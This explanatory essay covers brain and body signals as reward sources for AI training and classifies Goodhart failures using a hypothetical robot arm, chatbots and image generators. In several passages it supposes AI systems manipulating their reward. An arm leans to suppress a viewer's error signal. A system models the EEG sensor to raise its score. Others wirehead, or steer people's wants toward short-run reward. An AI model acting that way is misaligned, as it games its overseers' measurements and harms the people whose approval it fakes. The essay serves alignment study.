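# Brain and body signals of approval as rewards for AI: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures

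## What is a neural or physiological approval signal, and what does it stand for?

An approval signal is a measurement of brain or body activity that a developer uses as evidence that a person approves or disapproves of what an AI system did. It may be scalp voltage, blood oxygen in the outer brain, pulse or a smile. Developers usually teach an AI system what people want by asking people directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for chatbots, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with a high predicted rating. An approval signal replaces or supplements these ratings.

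In 2010, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez proposed rewarding a robot with the electrical brain activity of a person watching it work, in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*. They reasoned that some rewards are hard to write as a formula, and that brain activity may capture judgements specific to one user. Brain signals are also convenient because people can give feedback without speaking or moving, as in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026).

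The signal is a proxy for what the developer cares about. Proxies tend to fail once someone optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. An approval signal can fail in four ways: selection for a high score can pick out noise, leave the range in which anyone checked the signal, act on the signal's causes, or reward deliberate manipulation. All four depend on what lies between the signal and the approval it stands for.

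### From output to reward

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a mole on her arm is dangerous, and it answers that the mole is probably harmless but that a doctor should look at it. She notices the reassurance, perhaps skips the caveat, and judges the answer against what she had hoped or feared. As she does, groups of neurons fire together, blood flows to active tissue, and her heart and sweat glands react. A sensor picks up part of this activity, along with eye blinks, muscle tension and electrical interference. A decoder, a model the developer trained on earlier recordings, turns the new recording into a score M, such as a probability of 0.8 that she is satisfied. The learning algorithm receives M as its reward and makes similar outputs more likely.

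The developer wanted to know something else, namely whether she would stand by her approval if she were informed and had time to think. This is her considered approval, the goal G. Two gaps separate it from M. One lies between considered approval and response: her relief at "probably harmless" is real, and it would be just as real if the statement were false. The other lies between response and score, because sensors lose information and decoders misclassify. If R stands for the response, and if one could put all three quantities on a common scale, the total error would split in two:

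M − G = (R − G) + (M − R)

Better engineering shrinks only the second term. Even if the scanner and decoder measured the woman's relief perfectly, the developer would still not know whether she should have felt it.

Published accuracy figures measure how well M matches a label that the experimenters supplied, such as "the robot turned the wrong way". They are evidence about G only to the extent that the label agrees with what people would approve on reflection.

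### What each signal responds to

The main candidates differ in what sets them off, and none of them responds to approval as such.

| Signal | What the sensor picks up | What it mainly responds to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential (ErrP) | Scalp voltage, within about half a second of an event | Violated expectation | A good surprise may look like an error; a fault the person expected may not |
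| fNIRS | Blood oxygenation in the outer cortex, over seconds | Mental effort, attention, some rewarding events | Absorption in a good answer may resemble struggle with a bad one |
| fMRI in valuation regions | Blood oxygenation throughout the brain, over seconds | Expected reward, value, novelty, wanting | Wanting can rise without liking |
| Pulse | Heart rate | Arousal, exertion, breathing, posture | Delight and alarm can both raise it |
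| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | Arousal | It gives strength of feeling without direction |
| Facial expression | Movement of the facial muscles | Pleasure or displeasure, and social display | People smile out of politeness |

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) have the longest record as a reward for machines. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and an ErrP is a short run of peaks and troughs in that recording after an event that the observer perceives as an error. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes seven kinds. When a person steered a cursor and the machine moved it the other way, experimenters found a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a negative peak at 250, a second positive peak at 320 and a broad negative wave around 450. People who only watched a robot make an error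 produced a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative peak at 400. The review does not give a single waveform that identifies an ErrP in every setting, and it describes the meaning of the individual peaks as not fully understood.

"Violated expectation" describes the trigger better than "disapproval". One of the seven kinds appears when experimenters move a target while someone is reaching for it, even though nobody has made a mistake. Some of the peaks also resemble those evoked by a rare tone among common ones. An unexpectedly good answer could therefore, in principle, trigger one of these responses, while a poor answer from a chatbot the reader already distrusts might trigger very little.

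Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much oxygen the blood in the outer cortex carries. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) presents fNIRS as a complement to EEG, whose signals are short-lived and prone to artefacts. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can measure the deep structures involved in valuing things, which fNIRS cannot reach, but the person must lie still in a large machine.

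*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) surveys fMRI findings on value and reward. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, tracks the value of quite different kinds of goods, which is why neuroscientists speak of a common currency. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, tracks expected reward. The ventral striatum is also involved in effort and novelty-seeking, which makes its activity hard to interpret as approval.

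Signals from the body are cheaper than brain signals but less specific. Donoso lists heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity as possible additions to brain data, because they might reflect well-being, surprise, stress, attention, conflict or effort. A developer could not tell from a raised pulse alone which of these had occurred. Facial expression comes closest to separating good from bad. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) mentions it, with gesture, among the implicit signals that developers already use to train agents. However, people can partly control their facial expressions, unlike their sweating.

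### Why activity does not identify a state of mind

Neuroscientists find out what a signal responds to by presenting a stimulus and measuring the response. For example, they show people fearful faces and find that the amygdala becomes active. Using a signal to detect approval requires the opposite step, inferring the mental state from the activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Russell Poldrack made the weakness of this step widely known in 2006. The primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* illustrates it with the amygdala, which learning, surprise and attention also activate, so its activity alone is not enough to conclude that a person is afraid.

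Poldrack stated the problem in terms of Bayes' rule. Applied to approval, the rule reads:

P(approval | activity) = P(activity | approval) × P(approval) / P(activity)

In a hypothetical example, a brain region is active in 80% of the cases in which people approve of an output and in 40% of the cases in which they do not. If people approve of half the outputs, the probability that they approve when the region is active is 67%. If they approve of only one output in five, that probability falls to 33%, so the same activity now occurs more often without approval than with it. The signal would be more reliable if the region were more selective, meaning that it was active in fewer than 40% of the cases without approval.

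The brain regions involved in approval also respond to many other things. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex takes part in computing value, but also in thinking about oneself, moral judgement and planning, while the ventral striatum responds to food, money, company, jokes and prediction errors. ErrPs have the same problem. Researchers believe their main components arise in the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity many papers once took as a marker of mental conflict. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that this region also responds to gains and losses, and *When fixing problems kills personal development* adds that it responds to effort.

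Such inferences can still work, and *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls it too pessimistic to read Poldrack as ruling them out. According to *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, the pattern must be specific to the mental state. Decoders come closer to meeting this condition than single regions do, because they use patterns across many channels. Narrow tasks also help. If only two states are possible in an experiment, the decoder only has to tell those two apart, and it may do so very well. But that specificity depends on the task as much as on the brain, so a developer cannot assume it will hold in an open conversation, where a dozen other states are possible.

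Even a signal that reliably indicated reward could reflect either of two things, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting, in his technical sense, is the pull of a reward or of a reminder of it. In his work with rats, he judged wanting by how much effort they made to get food and liking by their faces, since rats lick their lips at a sweet taste much as infants do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum stopped seeking food, but their faces still reacted to sugar as before. With more dopamine, animals pursued sweet food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more. In human addiction, too, the craving for a drug can grow while the pleasure fades.

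An AI system with striatal activity as its reward might therefore learn to produce what people seek out. Considered approval is different from both wanting and liking. Someone may want the next item in a feed, not like it much, and later wish they had not opened the app.

### A complete system: the robot arm and the error response

A 2017 experiment by Kim and colleagues covers the whole chain from a machine's action to its reward, and brain activity was the only feedback the machine received while people used it. A participant made one of three hand gestures in front of a tracking camera, and a robot arm moved left, right or forward. The arm's controller had no preset mapping from gestures to movements. When it chose the wrong movement, the participant noticed the mismatch, which evoked an ErrP.

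To train the decoder, the researchers recorded EEG from 64 electrodes while participants watched four sets of 90 preprogrammed actions, ten of which were wrong in each set. They used these recordings to train a classifier for each person to separate wrong actions from correct ones, then used it while people controlled the arm themselves. The classifier examined two overlapping time windows around the start of each movement. The learner received a reward of 1 if the classifier found no error response (ErrP) in either window, and 0 otherwise. Approval in this system therefore meant that the classifier had detected no error response.

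The learner was a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses one action per round based on some context and observes the reward for that action only. The context was the shape and position of the hand. For each of the three movements, the algorithm estimated the expected reward and added a bonus for uncertainty, so that it would try movements whose rewards it could not yet predict well. It then picked the movement with the highest total.

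Seven people took part in the simulated version. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91%, with individual scores from 84% to 99% and a chance level of about 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong actions the decoder caught and the share of correct actions it passed. In 90 actions per person, the simulated arm made between 5 and 19 wrong moves, just under 10 on average, with significantly fewer in the second half than in the first. For the real arm, the researchers recorded nine people and excluded two, one because of a loose cable and one because of a slipped electrode cap. The remaining seven chose their gestures freely. Balanced accuracy was 90%, ranging from 73% to 98%, and the arm moved correctly in about 92% of 60 actions.

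These are good results for an early demonstration, but they rest on few events. The real arm made only four to seven mistakes with each person, and for one participant the decoder caught three of six. Missed errors did the most damage because the learner treated them as successes, and the arm went wrong most often with the two people for whom the decoder missed errors most often. The researchers also gave the learner a head start before each session by training it on a few examples of every gesture with simulated, flawless feedback. A trial with one participant and no head start was also stable.

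Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to other systems. Mistakes were rare in the training recordings, at 11%, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise rare events rather than wrong ones. The researchers suspected that frequent mistakes would weaken the ErrP and left the question to later work. More important, the task leaves almost no gap between a participant's immediate response and their considered approval. A participant who has just gestured "left" knows at once that a movement to the right is wrong, and further thought would not change that judgement. The experiment therefore measures how well EEG and a classifier recover a judgement that the person has already made correctly. Half a second after reading her answer, the woman with the mole has not made such a judgement, so no decoder could recover it.

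### Donoso's proposal for foundation models

Donoso would carry the approach over to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The method bears the name reinforcement learning from human brain, and it adds one term to the objective of ordinary RLHF. In slightly simplified notation, training would maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

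Here x is a prompt, y is the model's output, π_θ is the model being trained, and E is the average over prompts and the outputs π_θ generates for them. The first term, r, is the score from a reward model trained on people's stated preferences, as in RLHF. The second term, B, is a single number from a valuation-related brain signal for that prompt and output, which could come from the ventral striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and α sets its weight. The third term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under π_θ and its probability under π_ref. Averaged over outputs, this logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

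The weight α determines which answer training favours when the two sources disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two answers lie equally close to the reference model. The first has a reward-model score of 2.0 and a brain signal of 0.5, and the second has a score of 1.6 and a brain signal of 1.5. Their totals are equal when α is 0.4. With α at 0.3, the totals are 2.15 and 2.05, so training favours the first answer, which people rate higher. With α at 0.5, they are 2.25 and 2.35, so training favours the second, which activates the valuation regions more.

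Donoso also suggests more limited uses. For example, signs of low confidence could reduce the weight of a doubtful rating, or signs of novelty could show which outputs deserve a closer look. These uses depend less on the signal than B does, because the rating still determines the direction of training.

B can be a measured signal or a predicted one. Measuring it requires someone to read the output while a sensor records their reaction. During training, the model writes far more text than anyone could read, and its outputs change as it learns, so most of them will have no measured signal. RLHF solves the same problem with a reward model. Donoso's counterpart is a signal predictor, a model trained on existing recordings to estimate a person's signal from the prompt and output alone.

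The choice between the two changes what B is. A measured signal contains one person's actual reaction, along with noise. A signal predictor removes much of the noise and can score a million outputs overnight, but it adds a link to the chain because its score estimates what a sensor would have recorded from a hypothetical reader. If its developers pool recordings from many people, it also loses the judgement specific to one user, which was part of the original appeal. Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity but concedes that their training data may not cover the valuation signals the method needs.

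Donoso calls the paper theoretical and leaves testing any algorithm to later research, but cites a 2026 experiment with EEG and image generation as possible first support for the general idea.

### Whose preference counts

The proposal rests on the hope that brain recordings can reveal more about a person than her actions do. Donoso divides what one could know about a person into brain activity, the recordings that approximate it, and observable actions such as words and ratings. Every voluntary action originates in the brain, so recordings might contain things that actions don't show, such as hesitation, effort, confidence, and the value a person attaches to an option she did not choose. Some of these processes also occur without intent, which Donoso thinks gives the data a degree of objectivity that ratings lack.

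It is reasonable to hope that brain and body signals will capture some of what ratings miss. An annotator near the end of a shift may click "good" on an answer she did not follow, and a sign of confusion in her EEG would then be useful. If asked, she would probably agree that the click should count for less.

In *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025) distinguishes the values that a brain computes and acts on, V, from the person's welfare, U. Brain recordings are noisy evidence about V, but even better recordings would not determine U, because a claim about what makes a life go better is normative, and somebody has to state and defend it. The paper is an undergraduate's preprint with no experiment, but the argument is careful and draws on established work in behavioural economics.

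A simple model of self-control shows why. Let a person act on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

U_acted = λ · u_long + (1 − λ) · u_short

When a person encounters a drug, or a reminder of one, λ falls and u_short dominates the choice. Even if neuroscience could one day measure λ precisely, it would not follow that u_long is the person's true interest and u_short a lapse. Most people would make that judgement about addiction, and they may well be right, but it does not come from the brain data. Zhu adds that two models of a decision can fit the same behaviour and the same recordings and yet classify different choices as mistakes. In practice, an AI system that maximises striatal activation might steer people towards high short-run reward and low long-run welfare.

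Ratings face the same objection in principle, since a click is no more identical with welfare than a scan is. But a person can explain a rating, learn that the answer she rated was false and change her mind, whereas she cannot revise an ErrP on reflection. Donoso counts this automatic character as objectivity, but it is a drawback if the goal is considered approval, which adds reflection to a first reaction. Choosing that goal is a normative decision. Someone who equates welfare with felt pleasure would choose differently, and would find a much smaller gap between the goal and a good measure of liking.

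Donoso's formula keeps the ratings, so it leaves room for both views, but it does not settle which is right. Suppose the mole does look dangerous and the chatbot tells the woman plainly. She is frightened and her valuation signal drops, but she gives the answer the highest rating because she needed to know. α sets how much her fear counts against her rating, and we cannot determine the right value of α from recordings of her brain.

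## What are the four failures, and where in the signal chain does each arise?

With any α above zero, training makes outputs with a high brain score more common, whatever made the score high. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that at least four mechanisms produce this collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of all four and divides most of them into subtypes.

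In their models, a regulator wants to raise a goal G but can see only a measure M, so the regulator accepts only cases where M reaches some threshold. For an approval signal, the developer is the regulator, a case is one output shown to one person, and G and M keep their earlier meanings. A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising for M breaks the relation between M and G that made M worth using.

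### Regressional failure

In the simplest model, the score is the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

An output can score high because it is good or because the error happened to be positive, and most top scorers benefit from both. Selecting for high M therefore also selects for positive error. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman with the mole two equally good answers. While she reads the second, a muscle in her forehead tenses, the EEG electrodes pick it up, and the decoder returns 0.9 instead of 0.7. The learning algorithm then reinforces the second answer over the first because of a lucky reading. This error arises between response and score, in the term M − R. A passing good mood could similarly add error to the term R − G.

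How much of a high score is real depends on how noisy the score is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the answer for the case in which goal and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected excess of G = excess of M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

"Excess" means distance above the average, and Var is the variance. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in considered approval. The developer therefore gets less approval than the score suggests, but expected approval still rises with the score, so the top-scoring output remains the best choice available. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four failures and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

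### Extremal failure

A developer fits and checks a decoder on particular stimuli, people and conditions, which form its calibration range. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the relationship between M and G differs from the one in that range. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In what they call model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the developer has learned a simplified version of it. Take an invented example in which approval of an image depends on its vividness v:

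G = v − 0.1v²

The calibration images have a vividness between 0 and 1. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.1, so the developer could easily miss it in noisy data and fit M = v. An image generator that maximises M then makes its pictures more and more vivid. Approval peaks at 2.5 when v = 5 and falls back to zero at v = 10, while the score rises from 5 to 10.

In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point a:

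G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were built for. With an approval signal, the developer might calibrate the decoder on holiday photographs, and the generator might then produce a dense striped pattern unlike any of them. The visual cortex responds strongly and the decoder returns a high score, but nobody has observed what people think of an image with that score. The failure can arise in the decoder, in a signal predictor that stands in for it, or in the viewer's brain, if the pattern provokes a reaction that photographs do not.

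*Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an abstract case in which M and G have a real positive correlation. They follow a joint normal distribution, except that no point may lie further than a large distance from the centre. A developer who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest M will usually get a good G too. With enough draws, however, the chosen point will be next to the boundary, where M is as large as possible and G is only average, because the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation. A developer who tested only moderate selection would see only improvement.

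### Causal failure

A score can also lose its meaning through the steps an AI takes to raise it. The robot arm of Kim and colleagues lost its reward when the classifier caught the viewer's surprise at a wrong movement. Suppose a more flexible arm learned to lean to the right for a second before moving right. The viewer would see the mistake coming, her ErrP might weaken, and the arm would collect a reward for a movement that was still wrong. (Kim's arm could not have done this, since it had only three movements to choose from.)

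Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention. The arm acts on the viewer's expectations and so on her surprise, which lies on the path from the wrong movement to the score, and the score stops carrying information about the movement. They describe two other places to intervene:

- **A shared cause of goal and score.** Plain wording may help a reader understand an answer, which serves the goal, and also reduce the mental effort that fNIRS picks up, which raises the score. If training makes every answer as plain as possible, both may improve at first. But plainness no longer varies, so the remaining differences in score come from other things, and further selection by score may do little for approval.
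- **The score itself.** A bright flash at the moment of the mistake could make the viewer blink, and the electrical trace of the blink could drown out the ErrP. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of case to a teacher who changes the grades.

Of the three interventions, plain wording acts before the response, leaning acts on the response, and the flash acts at the sensor.

Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it disappears when one only selects cases with a high score, rather than causing the high score. A developer who picks movements without an ErrP from old recordings of the arm will mostly find correct ones. The failure arises when the arm can prevent an ErrP by leaning.

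The same overlooked cause can therefore lead to different failures. If a person's pulse rises both with her interest in an answer and with coffee, a developer who selects recordings with a high pulse has a noisier score than he thought, which makes the regressional failure worse. An AI system that learned to offer coffee before every answer would produce a causal failure. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) reports more generally that learning that ignores causal structure leads to misalignment between proxy and goal.

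### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure happens when someone with their own aim makes the score high in cases where the goal is not met. It can arise wherever that person has access to the signal chain.

The person wearing the headset has the most obvious access to the signal. Suppose a developer pays testers a bonus whenever the decoder reports satisfaction, and one tester discovers that thinking about her last holiday raises the decoder's score, M. She then thinks about it during every answer, good or bad. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The bonus gives the tester a reason to raise M, and she has found a cause of M that the developer had not considered.

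An adversary can also exploit the developer's selection without receiving any payment. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with two measures:

M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X

Suppose that the developer's score, M_R, rises with both approval and excitement, X, and that a seller of vitamins supplies some of the candidate answers. The subscript R stands for the regulator, here the developer, and A for the agent, here the seller. The seller's goal, G_A, is for an answer to promote his vitamins. He submits only answers with a high M_A, the product of X and G_A, so they are both exciting and favourable to vitamins. Excitement and promotion of vitamins may be unrelated among all possible answers, but they are correlated among the submitted ones. By selecting answers with high scores, the developer selects for excitement and therefore also for promotion of vitamins.

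### Where influence becomes manipulation

Causal and adversarial failures are hard to tell apart when the AI system itself acts on the signal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish them by who is acting. In a footnote about a teacher who changes grades, they treat the case as causal if the teacher is the regulator and as a separate case if the teacher is an agent. An AI system in training fits neither role well, because it is the developer's tool but also does things the developer never chose.

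People who apply the taxonomy run into this problem quickly. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a manager who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning. He notices that people agree with him more when he has more power, so he seeks power, without meaning to deceive anyone. The author classified the case as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

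Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for a model that "actively manipulates the proxy". They judged the GPT-3-series models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, but that judgement doesn't cover later systems. Their definition doesn't specify what counts as active, so it is unclear whether the leaning arm qualifies. Its behaviour raises its score, but its model may not represent the fact that someone is wearing a headset.

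Here, whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on whether the AI models the measurement. The failure is causal if reward has merely trained the AI to affect a cause of the signal. It is adversarial if the AI represents that a sensor and decoder are scoring someone and acts to raise that score. For example, an arm that leans because leaning was rewarded in the past is a causal case, but if its planning software works out that the headset detects surprise and makes the arm lean to prevent surprise, the failure is adversarial, even if the movement looks identical.

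This is a convention, and some cases will fall in between, because a neural network may represent the measurement only vaguely. I chose it for its practical use in predicting what happens if the developer replaces the EEG cap with a different sensor. A trained habit will continue until further training changes it, while a system that models the measurement can look for a way to influence the new sensor. Under the convention, the power-seeking manager is also a causal case, as long as he sincerely mistakes agreement for good reasoning.

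Gao and colleagues also use "causal" more broadly than Garrabrant. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer ones that are no better. They treat causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure and expect the two to behave alike in their experiments. By Garrabrant's test, padding an answer to make it longer would be a causal failure, but choosing the longer of two answers a model had already written would not.

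Wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, fits the categories least well. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider it alongside cases in which an AI changes what people want to make them easier to satisfy. They note that such behaviour could be called extremal, because it is far from typical actions, or causal, because the intervention breaks an empirical correlation. They leave open whether it is a fifth type. An AI that deliberately took over the decoder would be adversarial under the convention, though the mechanism would still be one of those they describe.

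### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional and extremal failure are defined statistically while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, and that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful. On reflection, the critic accepted that mixing these terms is probably the best anyone can do, and that "adversarial" is a good category but still needs subdividing. Manheim replied that every failure among several agents results from misaligned goals or poor coordination, and could also occur with one agent.

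That reply seems right, but it means that the four categories overlap. "Adversarial" describes who causes a failure, and the other three terms describe how it happens. The tester with her holiday memories and the vitamin seller are both adversaries, but she uses a causal route and the seller uses selection. A developer who has identified an adversary therefore still has to find the mechanism.

The critic's objection to "regressional" is harder to answer. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so choosing the tallest person will not find the best player. But if average ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest people, height is no worse a measure after the selection than before. The critic would therefore prefer to reserve Goodhart's name for losses beyond this expected error.

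The objection is sound for normally distributed noise, since the formula above implies that the goal keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall, and concluded that some other failure was at work or that the noise was of a different kind. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, optimising the measure can harm the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results as three regimes. As the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal, optimisation goes from useful (the benign regime) to useless (weak) to lowering the goal (strong).

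Developers who apply such results to brain signals cannot assume that the error is independent of the goal, since excitement may affect both. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. It finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if goal and error both have light tails, but that a heavy-tailed error can lead to over-optimisation in at least one constructed example. The term "regressional" is worth keeping because, with light-tailed noise, it describes a discount that a developer can estimate in advance. If a loose electrode occasionally produces enormous voltages, the same selection for error could make the top of the ranking worthless.

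The meanings of these names have also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four labels to coding agents, defines a regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, which would fit nearly any Goodhart failure. Its example is an agent that, when pushed hard to make code fast, writes code that nobody can maintain. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that looks more like an extremal failure.

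Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, proposes a rival scheme that classifies failures by the optimiser's mistake. It uses a diagram with arrows from an intervention to a target and from the target to its measure. An optimiser can be wrong about the structure (which variables affect which), the function (how one variable depends on another) or the randomness (the distribution of the chance components). Each mistake can be present from the start, appear because the world changes, or result from the optimiser's own action. In this scheme, causal failure is a mistake about structure, extremal failure is a special case of a mistake about function, and adversarial failure is a special case of the world changing after the optimiser has learned about it.

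The scheme helps a developer ask what he misunderstood, but it fits regressional failure less well. Mateusz treats the "noise" as an effect that the intervention has on the measure directly, without going through the target. The flash that makes a viewer blink fits this description, but a lucky EEG reading does not, because the answer on the screen did not affect the muscle in the woman's forehead. The developer chose the answer after the measurement, as best-of-n does, so Garrabrant's version is more useful for approval signals.

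### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a developer selects or trains outputs for a high score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n, in which a model produces n candidates and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The pressure is zero when n = 1 and grows with n.

KL divergence, the penalty in Donoso's formula, is a measure that also applies to training. It is expressed in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes a simple case in which a developer draws outputs until one falls into a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls into that set. Accepting only the top 1% therefore gives −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats.

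Best-of-100 is a little weaker than this, because the best of a hundred candidates falls short of the top 1% in about 37% of cases. To calculate its KL divergence, let u be the share of original outputs that score below the winner. A single random output is equally likely to land at any u, so its density is 1. The winner of n has density n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all lie below it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, taken over winners:

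KL = E[ln(n · u^(n−1))] = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. Because it grows only logarithmically with n, a developer would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n candidates are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long answers. For a robot arm that starts by choosing at random among three movements, the divergence cannot exceed ln 3, or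 1.10 nats, per choice, however strongly the arm is optimised.

The same number of nats can also reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A model can move far from its starting point in ways that don't affect the score, such as switching from British to American spelling, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL divergence is therefore suited to comparing runs of one method. The score itself is another possible measure for comparing different methods, and reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike by that measure.

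Demski and Garrabrant roughly expect regressional failure to appear first as optimisation becomes more powerful, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. Adversarial failure comes last partly because only a powerful search finds strategies that work against the searcher. But a human adversary can cause it without such a search, as the tester does when she thinks about her holiday and raises the score without changing the model's outputs, leaving the KL divergence at zero.

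## How much does measurement noise matter when outputs are selected by the signal?

Regressional failure requires only a noisy score and a choice among several outputs. It can happen without an adversary or a clever search. A short calculation gives the earlier formula for how much of a high score is real.

### How much of a high score is real

Let considered approval G and the noise be independent and normal, each with an average of zero, and let M = G + noise. The developer wants to know the average G among outputs with a given score. Suppose it is a fixed fraction b of the score, and choose b so that the remainder, G − bM, is uncorrelated with M:

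Cov(G − bM, M) = Var(G) − b · Var(M) = 0

b = Var(G) / Var(M) = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score, which leaves

E[G | M] = bM

Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise with other distributions, if G is normally distributed and the noise stays within narrow limits.

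The fraction b is the square of the correlation between G and M. Suppose G has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5. Then b is 0.25 and M has a variance of 4, three quarters of which is noise. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Since M has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an M of about 5.0 but a G of only about 1.25.

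A score with a correlation of 0.5 ranks two random outputs correctly two times in three. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of outputs to the reward a developer loses by optimising it.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's approval | Approval with a noiseless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
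| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Noise removes much of the benefit of selection. Picking the best of 100 candidates with this score works about as well as picking the best of six with a perfect one. As the developer selects from more candidates, approval rises in every row, but the gap between the winner's score and its approval also widens, so the score predicts approval less accurately.

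Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They prove that as the selection threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among the outputs above it shrinks towards zero, even while their average approval keeps growing. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.5 among all outputs to about 0.18 among the top 1%. A developer who inspected only the top outputs might conclude that the signal was nearly useless, even though selecting by it had raised their average approval.

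The pattern has limits, even without the heavy-tailed errors that can reverse it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider normal error that depends on the goal. If c is the covariance between the two, the fraction becomes

b = (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps b positive. This may not hold for a weak brain signal, and in the example the error has three times the variance of the goal. If c were below −1, b would be negative and selecting for a high score would lower approval. That would require a correlation between error and approval below about −0.58, which is strong but conceivable if, say, alarming falsehoods excited readers much more than sound answers did.

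### Accepting and rejecting images by EEG

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used an EEG decoder to decide whether an image generator should try again. They intend the interface for users who cannot easily speak or type, such as people with motor neurone disease.

Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers trained several decoders on the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press. The best decoder, which another team had pretrained on large EEG datasets, reached 80.68% accuracy on equal numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory trials.

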